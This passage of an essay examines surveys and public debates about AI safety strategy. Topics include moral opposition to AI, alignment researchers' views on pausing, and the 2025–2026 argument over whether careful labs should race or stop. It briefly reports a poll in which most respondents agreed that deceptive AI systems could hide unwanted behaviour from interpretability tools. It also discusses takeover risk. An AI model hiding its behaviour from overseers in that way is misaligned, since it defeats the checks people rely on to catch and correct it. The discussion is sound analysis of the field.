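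Restrictions can also cause harm. *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy* argues that much harm reduction repairs damage done by punitive drug laws. A safety researcher might similarly oppose a slowdown because she expects it to let a less careful company or country take the lead. Her prediction is as hard to check as the claim about drug laws.

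## What surveys show about moral conviction over AI

Psychologists have asked the American public about uses of AI such as art and chatbots, with questions much like those they asked about genetically modified crops, but they haven't asked about slowing AI down. Researchers who survey the AI safety community have asked about a slowdown, but not whether anyone's position is absolute.

### The public and moral opposition to AI

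Psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues report four studies in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found that AI was moralized about as much as genetically modified crops and vaccines. Their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that AI ranked above both and that its moralization rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. However, editors choose headlines to attract readers, so the rise may reflect editorial choices more than public attitudes.

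The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. A minority opposed each application, ranging from 6% to 44%.

To measure consequence insensitivity, the researchers asked opponents whether their view would change if AI proved safe and beneficial. Most said it would not. Most also showed quantity insensitivity and universalism, meaning they thought a practice was wrong everywhere, whatever local people thought of it. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. The fourth application, which seems to have been chatbots, was an exception.

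Absolute opponents are therefore a minority of the public. For example, if 60% of opponents gave the absolute answer, absolute opponents would make up about 4% of Americans for the least opposed application and 26% for the most opposed. These figures could be too high, because people who say "no matter what" about AI may mean it as loosely as people did about crops. Yoel Inbar, one of the researchers, also worked on the disputed crop surveys.

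Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether people have separate concerns about each application. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for checking which underlying attitudes best explain a pattern of answers. A single general attitude, which they call moralization, fitted best, so someone who objected to AI art was likely to object to legal AI too.

But a general attitude can come from a factual belief. If you think a builder is careless, you won't want him to fix your roof, your wiring or your stairs. Similarly, someone who thinks AI systems often make things up could object to most uses of them without having a moral rule against AI.

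Opponents typically explained themselves with practical reasons, which the researchers regard as rationalizations. If someone offers three reasons in turn and each fails under mild scrutiny, the researchers write, "you're probably not watching someone think." That inference is too quick, since people often do have three reasons for a view. It would be more suspicious if the person gave up two reasons that had mattered to them and remained just as opposed.

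In the last study, earlier participants returned after 75 or 573 days for a task in which using AI could help them. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. People were evidently willing to give up this help for their view. But this doesn't mean that their judgement was distorted, since someone can refuse to use AI on moral grounds and still judge accurately how useful it would be.

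The researchers have opinions about AI too. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author, called AI "despite all the hype and doom, normal technology" when he introduced an essay on the findings, Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). Moral opposition to AI will look stranger to someone who believes that than to someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10%. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello agrees that a moral rule against AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

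### Why people accept some uses of AI

Another study suggests that people pay a good deal of attention to consequences. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each person saw 12 and ticked which of five qualities applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. They then rated how acceptable each was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant.

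The researchers predicted each use's average rating from its five qualities, using a formula fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between uses, compared with 69.6% when they were based only on risk and benefit. Expected consequences therefore explain much of what the public accepts, but people also seem to mind dishonesty and unnaturalness for their own sake.

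These percentages describe averages, which are far easier to predict than one person's opinion. People might also have ticked "risky" simply because they disliked a use. To address this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, so that both groups counted equally. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, about half as much as before.

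People who accepted a use of AI and people who rejected it largely agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69), but agreed much less about which were more beneficial (0.20). As in Baron's cloning experiment, either the dislike or the doubt about benefits could have come first. If the AI safety camps resemble the public, they may find it easier to agree about the dangers of each other's plans than about their benefits.

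The two studies are compatible because Eriksson and colleagues explain why the average American accepts some uses of AI more than others, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues ask why some Americans object more than others. A small group could refuse every use on principle without changing how the uses rank in average acceptance.

People can hold a strong moral conviction and still care about outcomes. In research on autonomous weapons, Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *A theory of public attitudes and emerging military technologies*, classify people by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction and, separately, by whether they care about the inherent nature of the weapons or the results of using them.

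A survey that measured only the strength of people's convictions would not show whether those convictions depend on AI's expected consequences. Two campaigners might want a halt equally strongly, one because she expects AI to kill people and the other because she thinks it wrong in itself to build a mind greater than our own. The survey would give them the same score, although good evidence that alignment was nearly solved should change only the first campaigner's mind.

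### What alignment researchers thought in 2024

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, more than 60% of the alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

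Even before the companies called for a slowdown in 2026, many people in technical jobs also favoured one. They generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable. AI has advanced so much since then that they might answer differently today.

Some readers doubted that the respondents were typical. One researcher gave up partway because the survey was long and many questions seemed pointless, and guessed that those who finished were mostly junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

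Another respondent heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a research programme that was short of money, and filled it in largely so that the camp would get the $40 donation. Among the alignment researchers, 37 people chose the camp for their donation, more than chose any other organisation, although only 7 participants said they were involved with it.

This respondent also compared researchers by experience. About 55% of those who had published an alignment paper supported a pause or dramatic slowing, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. If newcomers were overrepresented, the overall figure overstates support in the field. But more than half of each group agreed, so the basic finding probably holds. Anyone who recruits for an experiment through the same forums would face the same uncertainty about who is missing from the sample.

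### What a liberty score can predict

AE Studio also gave its participants personality tests and a questionnaire about moral values. It fed the scores into a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they scored above 3 for conscientiousness. The random forest predicted researchers' opinions about alignment better than chance. Liberty, which reflects how much a person values individual freedom and resists government control, was the most useful single score for predicting responses to the statement about pausing.

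Berg, who helped write up the survey, said in a comment that liberty therefore seems to mediate researchers' willingness to support a pause. Mediation is a causal claim, and the program can't establish it, because liberty scores could predict support for a pause without causing it. The scores may correlate with a researcher's politics, nationality or employer, any of which might be the real influence.

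A ranking of features also doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, or whether a high liberty score made support more or less likely. With only about 125 people and many overlapping traits, a different trait might well rank first in another sample.

A government ban on training large models restricts what people may do, so a love of liberty wouldn't be distorting researchers' judgment if it turned them against a pause. AE Studio didn't test whether love of liberty also affected factual estimates, such as how many months a Chinese company would need to catch up.

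### Two policies in one question

The statement about "pausing or dramatically slowing" has a simpler fault because it joins two policies. A researcher might want AI to advance at a quarter of its present speed but think a complete stop would be a disaster. She has no good way to answer, because if she agrees, AE Studio counts her with people who want all training to stop tomorrow. The statement also doesn't specify who would slow down, for how long, or whether their rivals would do the same.

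Support for a pause can depend heavily on its details. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal 2025 poll on LessWrong, listed each policy separately. The 30 or so voters most strongly supported an immediate global pause. They also strongly supported slowing AI progress, but gave almost no support to a pause by one country alone. Many people could therefore have agreed with AE Studio's statement and still opposed a particular pause proposed later.

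Voters in the poll also mostly agreed that it was okay to work on safety at an AI company, even one of the less safe ones. So within this small group, people who wanted a global pause didn't usually condemn safety researchers inside the companies. The poll's author warned that the voters could be very unrepresentative.

Polls can correct some mistaken ideas about the other side. In a discussion titled *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, one person concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". Someone else polled EA Forum users. Of the 39 votes, 13% were for never building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most kinds of work), 26% for some kind of pause now, and 21% for a pause after a particular event or threshold. Only 5% were for speeding up AI at a safe American company.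 But the original complaint was mainly about who has the money and power, and a poll of ordinary users can't measure that.

### Wrong guesses about colleagues

AE Studio asked participants what they believed and what they thought their community believed. Alignment researchers correctly guessed that their colleagues found evaluations and interpretability the most promising kinds of technical work and theory the least promising.

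On other questions, the researchers misjudged their colleagues' views. They expected their colleagues to see progress in capabilities as incompatible with alignment, but most did not. They also expected most colleagues to predict AGI within five years, but most didn't expect it so soon. And they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

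Mistakes like these could make group pressure worse. If a researcher wrongly believes that all her colleagues disapprove of work that advances capabilities, she may hide her own view to keep their approval. Her colleagues then hear less dissent and wrongly assume that she disapproves too. The group could end up defending an opinion that few of its members hold.

The mismatch may instead be due to who took the survey. Participants were guessing what the whole field thought, but AE Studio could compare their guesses only with the answers of the people who took part. If senior researchers expected AGI sooner and were too busy to fill in the survey, the guesses may have been right about the field. AE Studio also asked people about their own community, not a rival one, so the results don't show whether advocates of a slowdown misjudge technical researchers, or the reverse.

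### The summit survey of 2026

A more senior group answered questions in February 2026, before a summit for people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Among the 59 attendees who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25%, but estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

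The organisers asked which of 14 areas most needed significantly more resources, and let each person choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy came top. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it.

The question was about where to put additional resources, so the result doesn't show that respondents reject the technical approach. People who think technical research is vital may also think it already gets plenty. Support for advocacy doesn't necessarily mean support for a slowdown either, since people can also campaign for outside testing or better security. The organisers didn't offer a slowdown as a separate category when they asked about risks, and one attendee commented that they should have.

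The answers about misaligned AI suggest that factual beliefs explain some of the disagreement. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. That makes sense if they want to use limited money well, although they could have picked up both their forecasts and their priorities from the same friends.

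Critics objected to the guest list. One thought the attendees came largely from one cluster of like-minded organisations and represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also complained that the organisers had circulated memos urging more attention to AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a dictator using AI to seize permanent power. Attendees most wanted more resources for that risk, with 43 of the 59 in favour.

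The organisers conceded that the memos may have influenced some people, but thought many had answered before reading them. Another critic said a better test of diversity was whether the summit had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each faction, including PauseAI and academic machine learning. An attendee thought about half the factions on the critic's list were decently represented.

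Even a perfect list of invitees wouldn't remove every selection effect. People who think AGI is a century away rarely become leaders in AI safety, so a survey of leaders will find more worry about AI than a survey of all experts would.

### Hostility between factions

Each camp regards some of the other's choices as mistakes. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 people in the field what the AI safety movement had got wrong. Common answers included "advocating for an unhelpful pause to AI development" and feeding a race by supporting the leading AI companies. The interviewer warns that these were loose conversations with an unrepresentative group. People can also think a strategy is mistaken without despising those who follow it.

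The closest thing to a measure of hostility comes from a related dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. AI ethics researchers tend to study harms that existing systems do, such as discrimination, and some of them think that AI safety researchers neglect these harms. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) explains that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the two fields treat each other: they may confront each other radically, ignore each other's concerns, coexist in separate compartments, or try to build critical bridges.

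*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports how often published AI ethics and AI safety papers neglect or confront each other's field. Three quarters of AI ethics papers never mention AI safety. Among those that do, 5.5% confront it radically, compared with 0.9% of AI safety papers that mention AI ethics. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but confrontation is rare on both sides, and mutual neglect is much more common.

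AI ethics researchers may have more to complain about, so the difference doesn't show that they are less fair. Reviewers and editors discourage insults in papers, so arguments on social media are probably rougher. The camps favouring a slowdown and technical work may also be less separate than the two academic fields, since many people favour both.

The newest polls of the alignment community again measure opinions. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) put disputed claims to a panel of 14 researchers and then to anyone who visited the EA Forum. Their organisation, CaML, which works on making AI compassionate, later published the results in *What is the alignment community thinking*. Among the visitors, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was split, and some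 members said it would depend on how developers trained the systems.

The panel isn't a good guide to expert opinion. One critic pointed out that about five of its members work mainly on animal welfare or on whether machines could be sentient. CaML also found that people understood key words differently, so two people who agreed on the facts could still answer differently. When asked whether AI safety neglects the suffering of animals, those who agreed tended to compare the attention the field gives it with the amount of suffering, while those who disagreed compared that attention with how much the general public gives it.

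None of these surveys asked participants to judge a piece of evidence. Better samples and clearer wording would give a more accurate picture of what people in AI safety believe, but would not show how fairly they judge evidence. Someone who expects interpretability to fail might read a strong interpretability paper fairly or dismiss it after the first page, and would give the same survey answers either way. The same is true of a technical researcher who doubts that treaties work and is given a good study of inspections.

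## The argument of 2025 and 2026 over stopping or staying

Public arguments among people in AI safety show the reasons they give each other, as well as the beliefs that surveys record. Between October 2025 and December 2026, several well-known writers argued over whether safety-minded companies and their staff should stop building stronger AI or stay among the companies with the most capable systems. The writers mixed claims about outcomes, such as "the lead will be too short to use", with deontological claims and claims about their opponents' motives or character.

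Readers can check whether a writer answers the best opposing argument, concedes points and holds both sides to the same standard. Those checks don't reveal why the writer holds the view, because an honest person and a self-deceived one could publish the same paragraph.

### Two camps or two plans

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked LessWrong readers which side of the AI safety community they were on. In his description, Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because its members think someone will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country did. Camp B wants nobody to race. Tegmark thought the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban, divided people who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

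Some readers objected to the question. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post from the same month, classifies the work rather than the people. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard tends to choose Plan 1, and someone who thinks a treaty is unrealistic tends to choose Plan 2, but each can welcome the other's work. The post argues that Plan 2 has so much more funding that extra effort should go to Plan 1, even from people who place more hope in Plan 2.

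The author also feared that if people had to pick a side, they would treat support for a treaty as a mark of membership. Kahan gives the same warning about facts that become badges of a group. But nobody measured opinions before and after Tegmark's post, so we don't know whether it hardened anyone's views.

Tegmark's defenders replied that the division already existed and that someone had to name it. One argued that a vague common cause had let people who want to prevent superintelligence pass as allies of people who don't. Another compared calling this a difference of opinion to saying that statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer had nuanced views. That comparison assumes the question about AI is as settled as the one about smoking. The argument about allies is better, because a donor needs to know whether an organisation wants to stop the race or win it. Still, one commenter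 wanted a global agreement, safety research in case the agreement failed, and no unilateral halt by a relatively responsible company, and that position didn't clearly fit either camp.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* also makes claims about motives. It says that "Type 3" people want status and have persuaded themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. It predicts that if you ask them to support Plan 1, they "will rationalize some reason not to do so". The author calls these types oversimplified and sympathises with several reasons for not signing the statement. But a reader who forgets those qualifications can dismiss any objection to it as a Type 3 excuse.

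Under the post, a commenter listed ten biases that could lead people to Plan 2 for bad reasons, including a desire for wealth, a desire to feel important and annoyance at people who try to stop them. All ten may be real, but the list is one-sided. A critic of campaigners could write a similar list, starting with the pleasures of moral certainty and public attention.

The same commenter had also tried arguing piece by piece that alignment is difficult, and found that some people understood the argument but sincerely didn't accept it. The commenter was also unsure about some of the pieces, such as whether an AI would improve itself very suddenly. Another participant answered that people who claim a non-lethal superhuman AI is feasible should defend that claim against strong technical criticism. That demand is fair if people who call alignment hopeless have to meet it too.

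Tegmark also invited employees to promise their signatures on condition that a certain number of colleagues signed too. He had heard from someone at a leading company who would have signed the statement but feared for his career. The offer could distinguish employees who were afraid to sign from those who disagreed, since someone who would sign with ten colleagues but not alone evidently agrees with the statement. An OpenAI employee who opposed the statement replied that nobody there would suffer for signing.

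### Alexander's case for a fallback

A year later, Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* defended a position close to that of the commenter who fitted neither camp. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition of SURA in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. According to Alexander, SURA's supporters think that, whatever rivals do, companies convinced of the danger must stop on their own, their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and a country convinced of the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI by itself. He says they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

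Alexander compares two plans. Plan A, his first choice, is to work for a global pause. Plan C is everything people might do without one. In the version that caused the argument, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

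This is an argument about outcomes, and a little algebra shows where people can disagree with it. Let p be the chance that Plan A happens, a the chance that humanity survives if it does, and c the chance that humanity survives under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is

S = p·a + (1 − p)·c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 20%, a is 90% and c is 50%, so that S is 58%. Alexander thinks SURA damages Plan C, which needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If a campaign for SURA raised p to 25% but cut c to 40%, S would fall to 52.5%. He also thinks SURA would lower the chances of Plan A, which would make the loss larger.

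Suppose someone agrees with Alexander about everything except how hard alignment is during a race, and puts c at 10%. If SURA again raises p to 25% and cuts c by a fifth, to 8%, S rises from 26% to 28.5%. The same reasoning that leads Alexander to oppose SURA should therefore lead this person to favour it, and neither position requires a protected value or group loyalty.

The word "regardless" matters more for a study of bias because it turns each demand into a rule that no outcome could override. Alexander's definition of SURA therefore includes consequence insensitivity. The definition shows how he sees his opponents, but it isn't evidence that they would refuse to change their minds.

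Alexander also wrote that rationalists and effective altruists now had a consensus in favour of SURA, but the small LessWrong poll of 2025 found almost no support for a pause by one country alone. Opinion may have moved after the break-ins of July 2026, but neither 30 or so votes from a year earlier nor an impression of what people are saying online can show whether it did.

### A rule with room for exceptions

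Mowshowitz opened his 2 November reply by claiming that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, you should probably stop. He tried to state Alexander's arguments as Alexander would before answering them. He then agreed that Plan A is best but may well fail, and called this Alexander's strongest point.

His main disagreement is about small changes. Plan C might be ruined if every worried employee left at once, but we can't infer from that what happens when ten more people leave and explain why. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable versions of SURA probably help both plans, though he isn't sure. In the algebra above, if p rises to 25% and c stays at 50%, S rises from 58% to 60%.

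In one heading, he also calls building a thing that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", although he says he isn't a deontologist. The heading alone suggests a protected value, one that no benefit could justify violating. His rule is better read as a strong presumption against building, because he also writes that you need "a damn good reason" to continue, and a good enough reason could presumably justify it.

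Mowshowitz writes that alignment under Plan C could turn out to be either doomed or achievable, and that he respects people on both sides of the question. If this rule had distorted his estimates, we might expect him to call Plan C hopeless, because a hopeless plan can't supply a reason to keep building. He may still be biased in ways that his post doesn't show, but he sounds much less absolutist in the rest of the post than in its heading.

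### Pausing first and seeing who follows

The next day Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that ends if nobody else joins it. A leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and later improves the definition with other companies and governments. Staff move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs.

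This plan answers the complaint that supporters of stopping don't know what to do if the race continues. It also divides people who share the label SURA. Those who follow the rule "never help to build it" must object when training resumes, but those who want a pause because it might persuade others to join could accept that.

Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory, arguing that it is no easier to get a company to promise "we will pause if the others do" than to get it to pause now. The promise requires nothing until the others act, but the company must then decide whether its rivals have really paused. The evidence will be ambiguous, and companies don't tend to act on ambiguous evidence. If a rival announces a pause but its data centres still use as much electricity as before, it may be serving customers or secretly training a new model, and any executive who would rather not pause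 has an excuse to wait.

The point is good, but it also applies to Irving's own plan. A company that has paused must decide whether the others have followed, and it will face the same electricity bills. It could reduce the problem by setting a date when it pauses and resuming then unless particular rivals have let inspectors in. The dispute would then be about how much of its lead the company loses in the meantime. These are all claims about outcomes, and people who disagree about them can at least say what they would need to find out.

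### The cost of stopping too much

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, published *Live disagreements with people around me* on 10 November (Grace, 2026). She objects that sophisticated people worry about over-regulating AI when the stakes of under-regulating it are vastly greater. She also thinks that if humanity stopped developing AI, it would be unlikely to keep development stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear such a long stop to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again.

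Grace's language is emphatic, but she is comparing amounts, which people with quantity insensitivity don't do. She also says she may be missing something about the claim on restarting. Her opponents can point out that American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, so a country can hold back a useful technology for a generation without ever deciding to give it up. Grace could reply that a generation isn't forever, and that a 34-year delay would be a small loss if the alternative were a serious chance of extinction.

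The comparison is harder when a rule is badly designed rather than too strict. Grace expects regulatory mistakes to slow AI down, which she would welcome. But a rule could also slow only the most careful companies, and then the loss wouldn't be small by her own standards. How likely that is depends on which companies the rule covers and whether the less careful ones obey it.

Grace also disagrees with people who, as she describes them, think of the public as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. They might not accept that description. The underlying question of whether public pressure would produce useful laws is a factual one.

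### Universal rules and the good guys

On 28 November Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacked Plan C on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He compares the plan to the view of an American entrepreneur who wants his side to win the AI race. He grants that Alexander's plan is far more careful in tone, but he thinks the two are the same in substance, because in both the good guys accelerate to do what is needed before the bad guys catch up.

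Buterin bases his objection on a principle he learned from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, that you should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing to superintelligence is like violence in this respect.

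Suppose three companies each believe they are the most careful. If they all follow the rule "the most careful company should race", all three race, although at most one is right about itself. None would race if they all followed the rule "don't race". This reasoning is deontological in form, but a consequentialist can also accept it as a prediction of what happens when many people trust their own virtue.

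The weakness is that one company may ignore the rule. If two careful companies stop and a careless one continues, the world doesn't get the benefits of a rule that everyone follows. Buterin is also too quick to treat the two plans as the same. Plan C includes a joint pause and a period of alignment work just before superintelligence. Those steps would make a large difference if they happened and helped, so he needs to show that they wouldn't happen or wouldn't help.

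Buterin also thinks that his opponents, the Bay Area's AI thinkers, have shifted from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, meaning roughly from seeking terms that everyone could accept to hoping that a small group will win. This claim about group identity might be true, but they would write similar essays if they had simply lost hope of an agreement. He also writes that people who hear that AI companies fear their own product will naturally wonder whether they are looking at a death cult. Yet he calls Alexander one of his heroes and claims only medium confidence in his own argument, which is far from the outrage that Tetlock and colleagues describe.

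### What the analogies leave out

Alexander answered Buterin on X, and Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, quoted the answer at length on 3 December and replied to it. Alexander repeated that he wants a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the safety-minded companies. He doesn't accept that the better side should give up if both attempts fail. He offered four analogies, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers four others.

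| Writer | Analogy | Could your own side's action kill everyone? | Can somebody stop both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Supporting the Democrats as the lesser of two evils | No | No |
| Alexander | Arming Ukraine during the war | No | No |
| Alexander | Keeping nuclear weapons while enemies have them | Perhaps | No |
| Alexander | Staying on Twitter so that bad people don't dominate it | No | No |
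| Pace | A militia plans a coup in Mexico to forestall one by drug cartels | No | Yes, the government |
| Pace | A country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons for human extinction because a rival is doing so | Yes | Yes, a stronger country |
| Pace | A firm builds a deadly social network to compete with another | Yes | No |
| Pace | A safety company starts on a doomsday device because a rival is building one | Yes | No |

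The last two columns explain much of why each set of cases persuades its author. In most of Alexander's cases, your own side's actions harm some people at worst, and nobody can make both sides stop. In most of Pace's, your own side may kill everyone, and in two of them you are the authority who could stop both sides.

Changing one detail can reverse the effect of an analogy. If every shell that Ukraine fired had a 10% chance of destroying the planet, few people would want to arm Ukraine. In Pace's analogy, the safety company is only "slightly smarter about safety" than its rival. More people might stay if the safety company's device were a hundred times less likely to go off and the rival were certain to finish one. So the analogies mostly restate the disagreement about how dangerous a careful company's AI would be and whether governments could stop everyone.

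They also answer different questions. Alexander asks what a good person should do when the other side won't stop. Pace ends each story by asking whether to punish or condemn the second group as well as the first, or to join it. You could think both companies deserve blame and still believe the world is safer if you work at the better one.

Pace calls Alexander's position deeply distasteful and says that many people Alexander respects think it morally wrong. This shows that defending Plan C brought social disapproval by the end of 2026, at least in this circle. But Pace doesn't try to shut Alexander out. He writes that he doesn't want to win through sheer volume of criticism and that Alexander owes him no reply.

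Defenders of staying also use loaded words. Alexander compares stopping to "surrender" and quitting to deserting an army, which makes the person who leaves sound like a traitor. He also caricatures his critics as repeating one question in capitals with ever more exclamation marks. If it is unfair to settle whether someone should stay or leave by using the phrase "doomsday device", it is also unfair to settle it by using the word "desert".

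### Ngo's history of alignment research

Richard Ngo, who worked at Google DeepMind and then OpenAI, had already questioned whether safety researchers could judge their own usefulness. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that these researchers did a great deal over the past decade to make AI more capable. If he is right, the choice between slowing AI and doing technical research is less clear, because some of the research has sped AI up.

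His main example is training models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers at all three leading companies developed this method as a step towards supervising stronger systems, and it made chatbots pleasant to use. At OpenAI, some of them also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make it more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI.

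Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead. Ngo replies by citing an OpenAI test in which people preferred a small model trained on ratings to a model more than 100 times its size. One researcher objected that the small model had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters. This is an ordinary dispute about cause and effect, and both men could be reasoning honestly.

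Ngo also criticises the overhang argument, a common defence of faster progress. It holds that if chips pile up while researchers hold back, a later discovery could put them all to use at once, and AI might advance too quickly for anyone to react. It is therefore safer to make progress now and use up the spare capacity. Ngo objects that people have applied this argument to one cause of progress after another, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would limit the overall pace. If they speed up algorithms, investment and chip supply, no shortage remains to slow progress.

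The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" has a similar flaw. Ngo observes that the person most likely to do it was often another safety researcher, who gave the same excuse. Two people can produce the race they both fear even if each is right that their own restraint would achieve little.

Much of this is about outcomes, but Ngo also makes claims about motives. His evidence for them varies in quality, and the best of it is about himself. He admits that he once downvoted a LessWrong post about the community's failure to challenge AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also says that prestige was a large part of why he joined the company. People misremember their motives, but these admissions embarrass him, so they deserve more weight than accusations that suit him. His account of the vote is also one of the few first-hand accounts of someone in this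 field judging an argument by how it might affect his group.

Ngo's inferences about other people are weaker. Some researchers had said that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards. Researchers at the same companies then applied reinforcement learning to language models. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the safety argument was insincere. But the researchers who made the argument may not have done this work, or they may have thought a little reinforcement learning was safe enough.

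Sam Altman's case is harder to explain away. Altman had argued that faster progress would help prevent an overhang of computing power, but Ngo later heard that he planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the overhang. Ngo concluded that Altman had been dishonest about his motives. The two positions conflict, but public statements alone rarely show whether a person changed his mind, never connected the two subjects or didn't mean what he said.

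Ngo also criticizes the movement to pause or stop AI. He admires its courage, but thinks its members aren't clear enough about politics to tell which of their strategies might help a dictator. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He later withdrew an example about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after readers gave him new evidence.

In a reply to Ngo's post, one researcher warned about both sides. He wrote that his group had held back ideas that might have made AI more capable, got almost no credit for it, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. In his experience, people rarely choose knowingly to endanger everyone for a salary, because their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. Intelligence just gives them better justifications. But he also compared letting fear of extinction overrule everything else to giving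 up sex for fear of hell, and thought it a poor state of mind for research. He was drawing on personal observation rather than a study.

### When staying becomes a fixed commitment

Alexander puts a global pause first, so he doesn't treat the race as sacred. But others could support Plan C in a way that no evidence would change. They could say that the plan is working if the careful companies have a long lead, and that those companies must race harder if the lead is short. Someone who would defend the plan whatever the lead turned out to be isn't weighing outcomes, and neither is someone who says "never build it, no matter what".

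The length of the lead therefore matters. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique by a LessWrong user, describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the strongest AI it can control, pausing to use its lead for alignment work, and then gambling on a single decisive act to make the world safe. CA23 writes that the current situation suggests a lead of less than one month. If a supporter of Plan C had been counting on a year of alignment work, that estimate should lower her value of c a good deal. She could reasonably dispute the estimate, or explain why a month would be enough when AI does most of the research. If she dismisses it without doing either, her confidence in the plan rests on something other than the lead.

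CA23 doesn't treat leaving the frontier as obviously right either. Before criticising the strategy of staying, the post gives six points in its defence, including that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. It also concedes that the strategy might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI were negligible, though Evan Hubinger, for one, clearly doesn't think the risk is negligible.

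Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier, and saw this as a sign that staff had gradually got used to the change. Their silence is poor evidence of that, because employees may have agreed with the decision, objected in private or left without saying why. A few weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned publicly. The fact that he left while others stayed doesn't show that bias drove either choice.

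The most encouraging exchange of that autumn attracted much less attention. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), two LessWrong users wrote opposing statements, exchanged them privately and revised them until both were ready to publish. They report that they convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer in their positions. They had chosen to debate this way, so they were probably more open to persuasion than most people. Not having to concede points in front of an audience may also have helped. They published only their final statements, so readers can't tell which arguments changed whose mind.

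## Signs that would show biased judgement

Honest people often disagree after seeing the same evidence, so a disagreement about an AI safety paper doesn't by itself show bias. To detect bias, researchers need situations in which a biased judge and an honest one would respond differently.

### Why shared evidence may not settle a dispute

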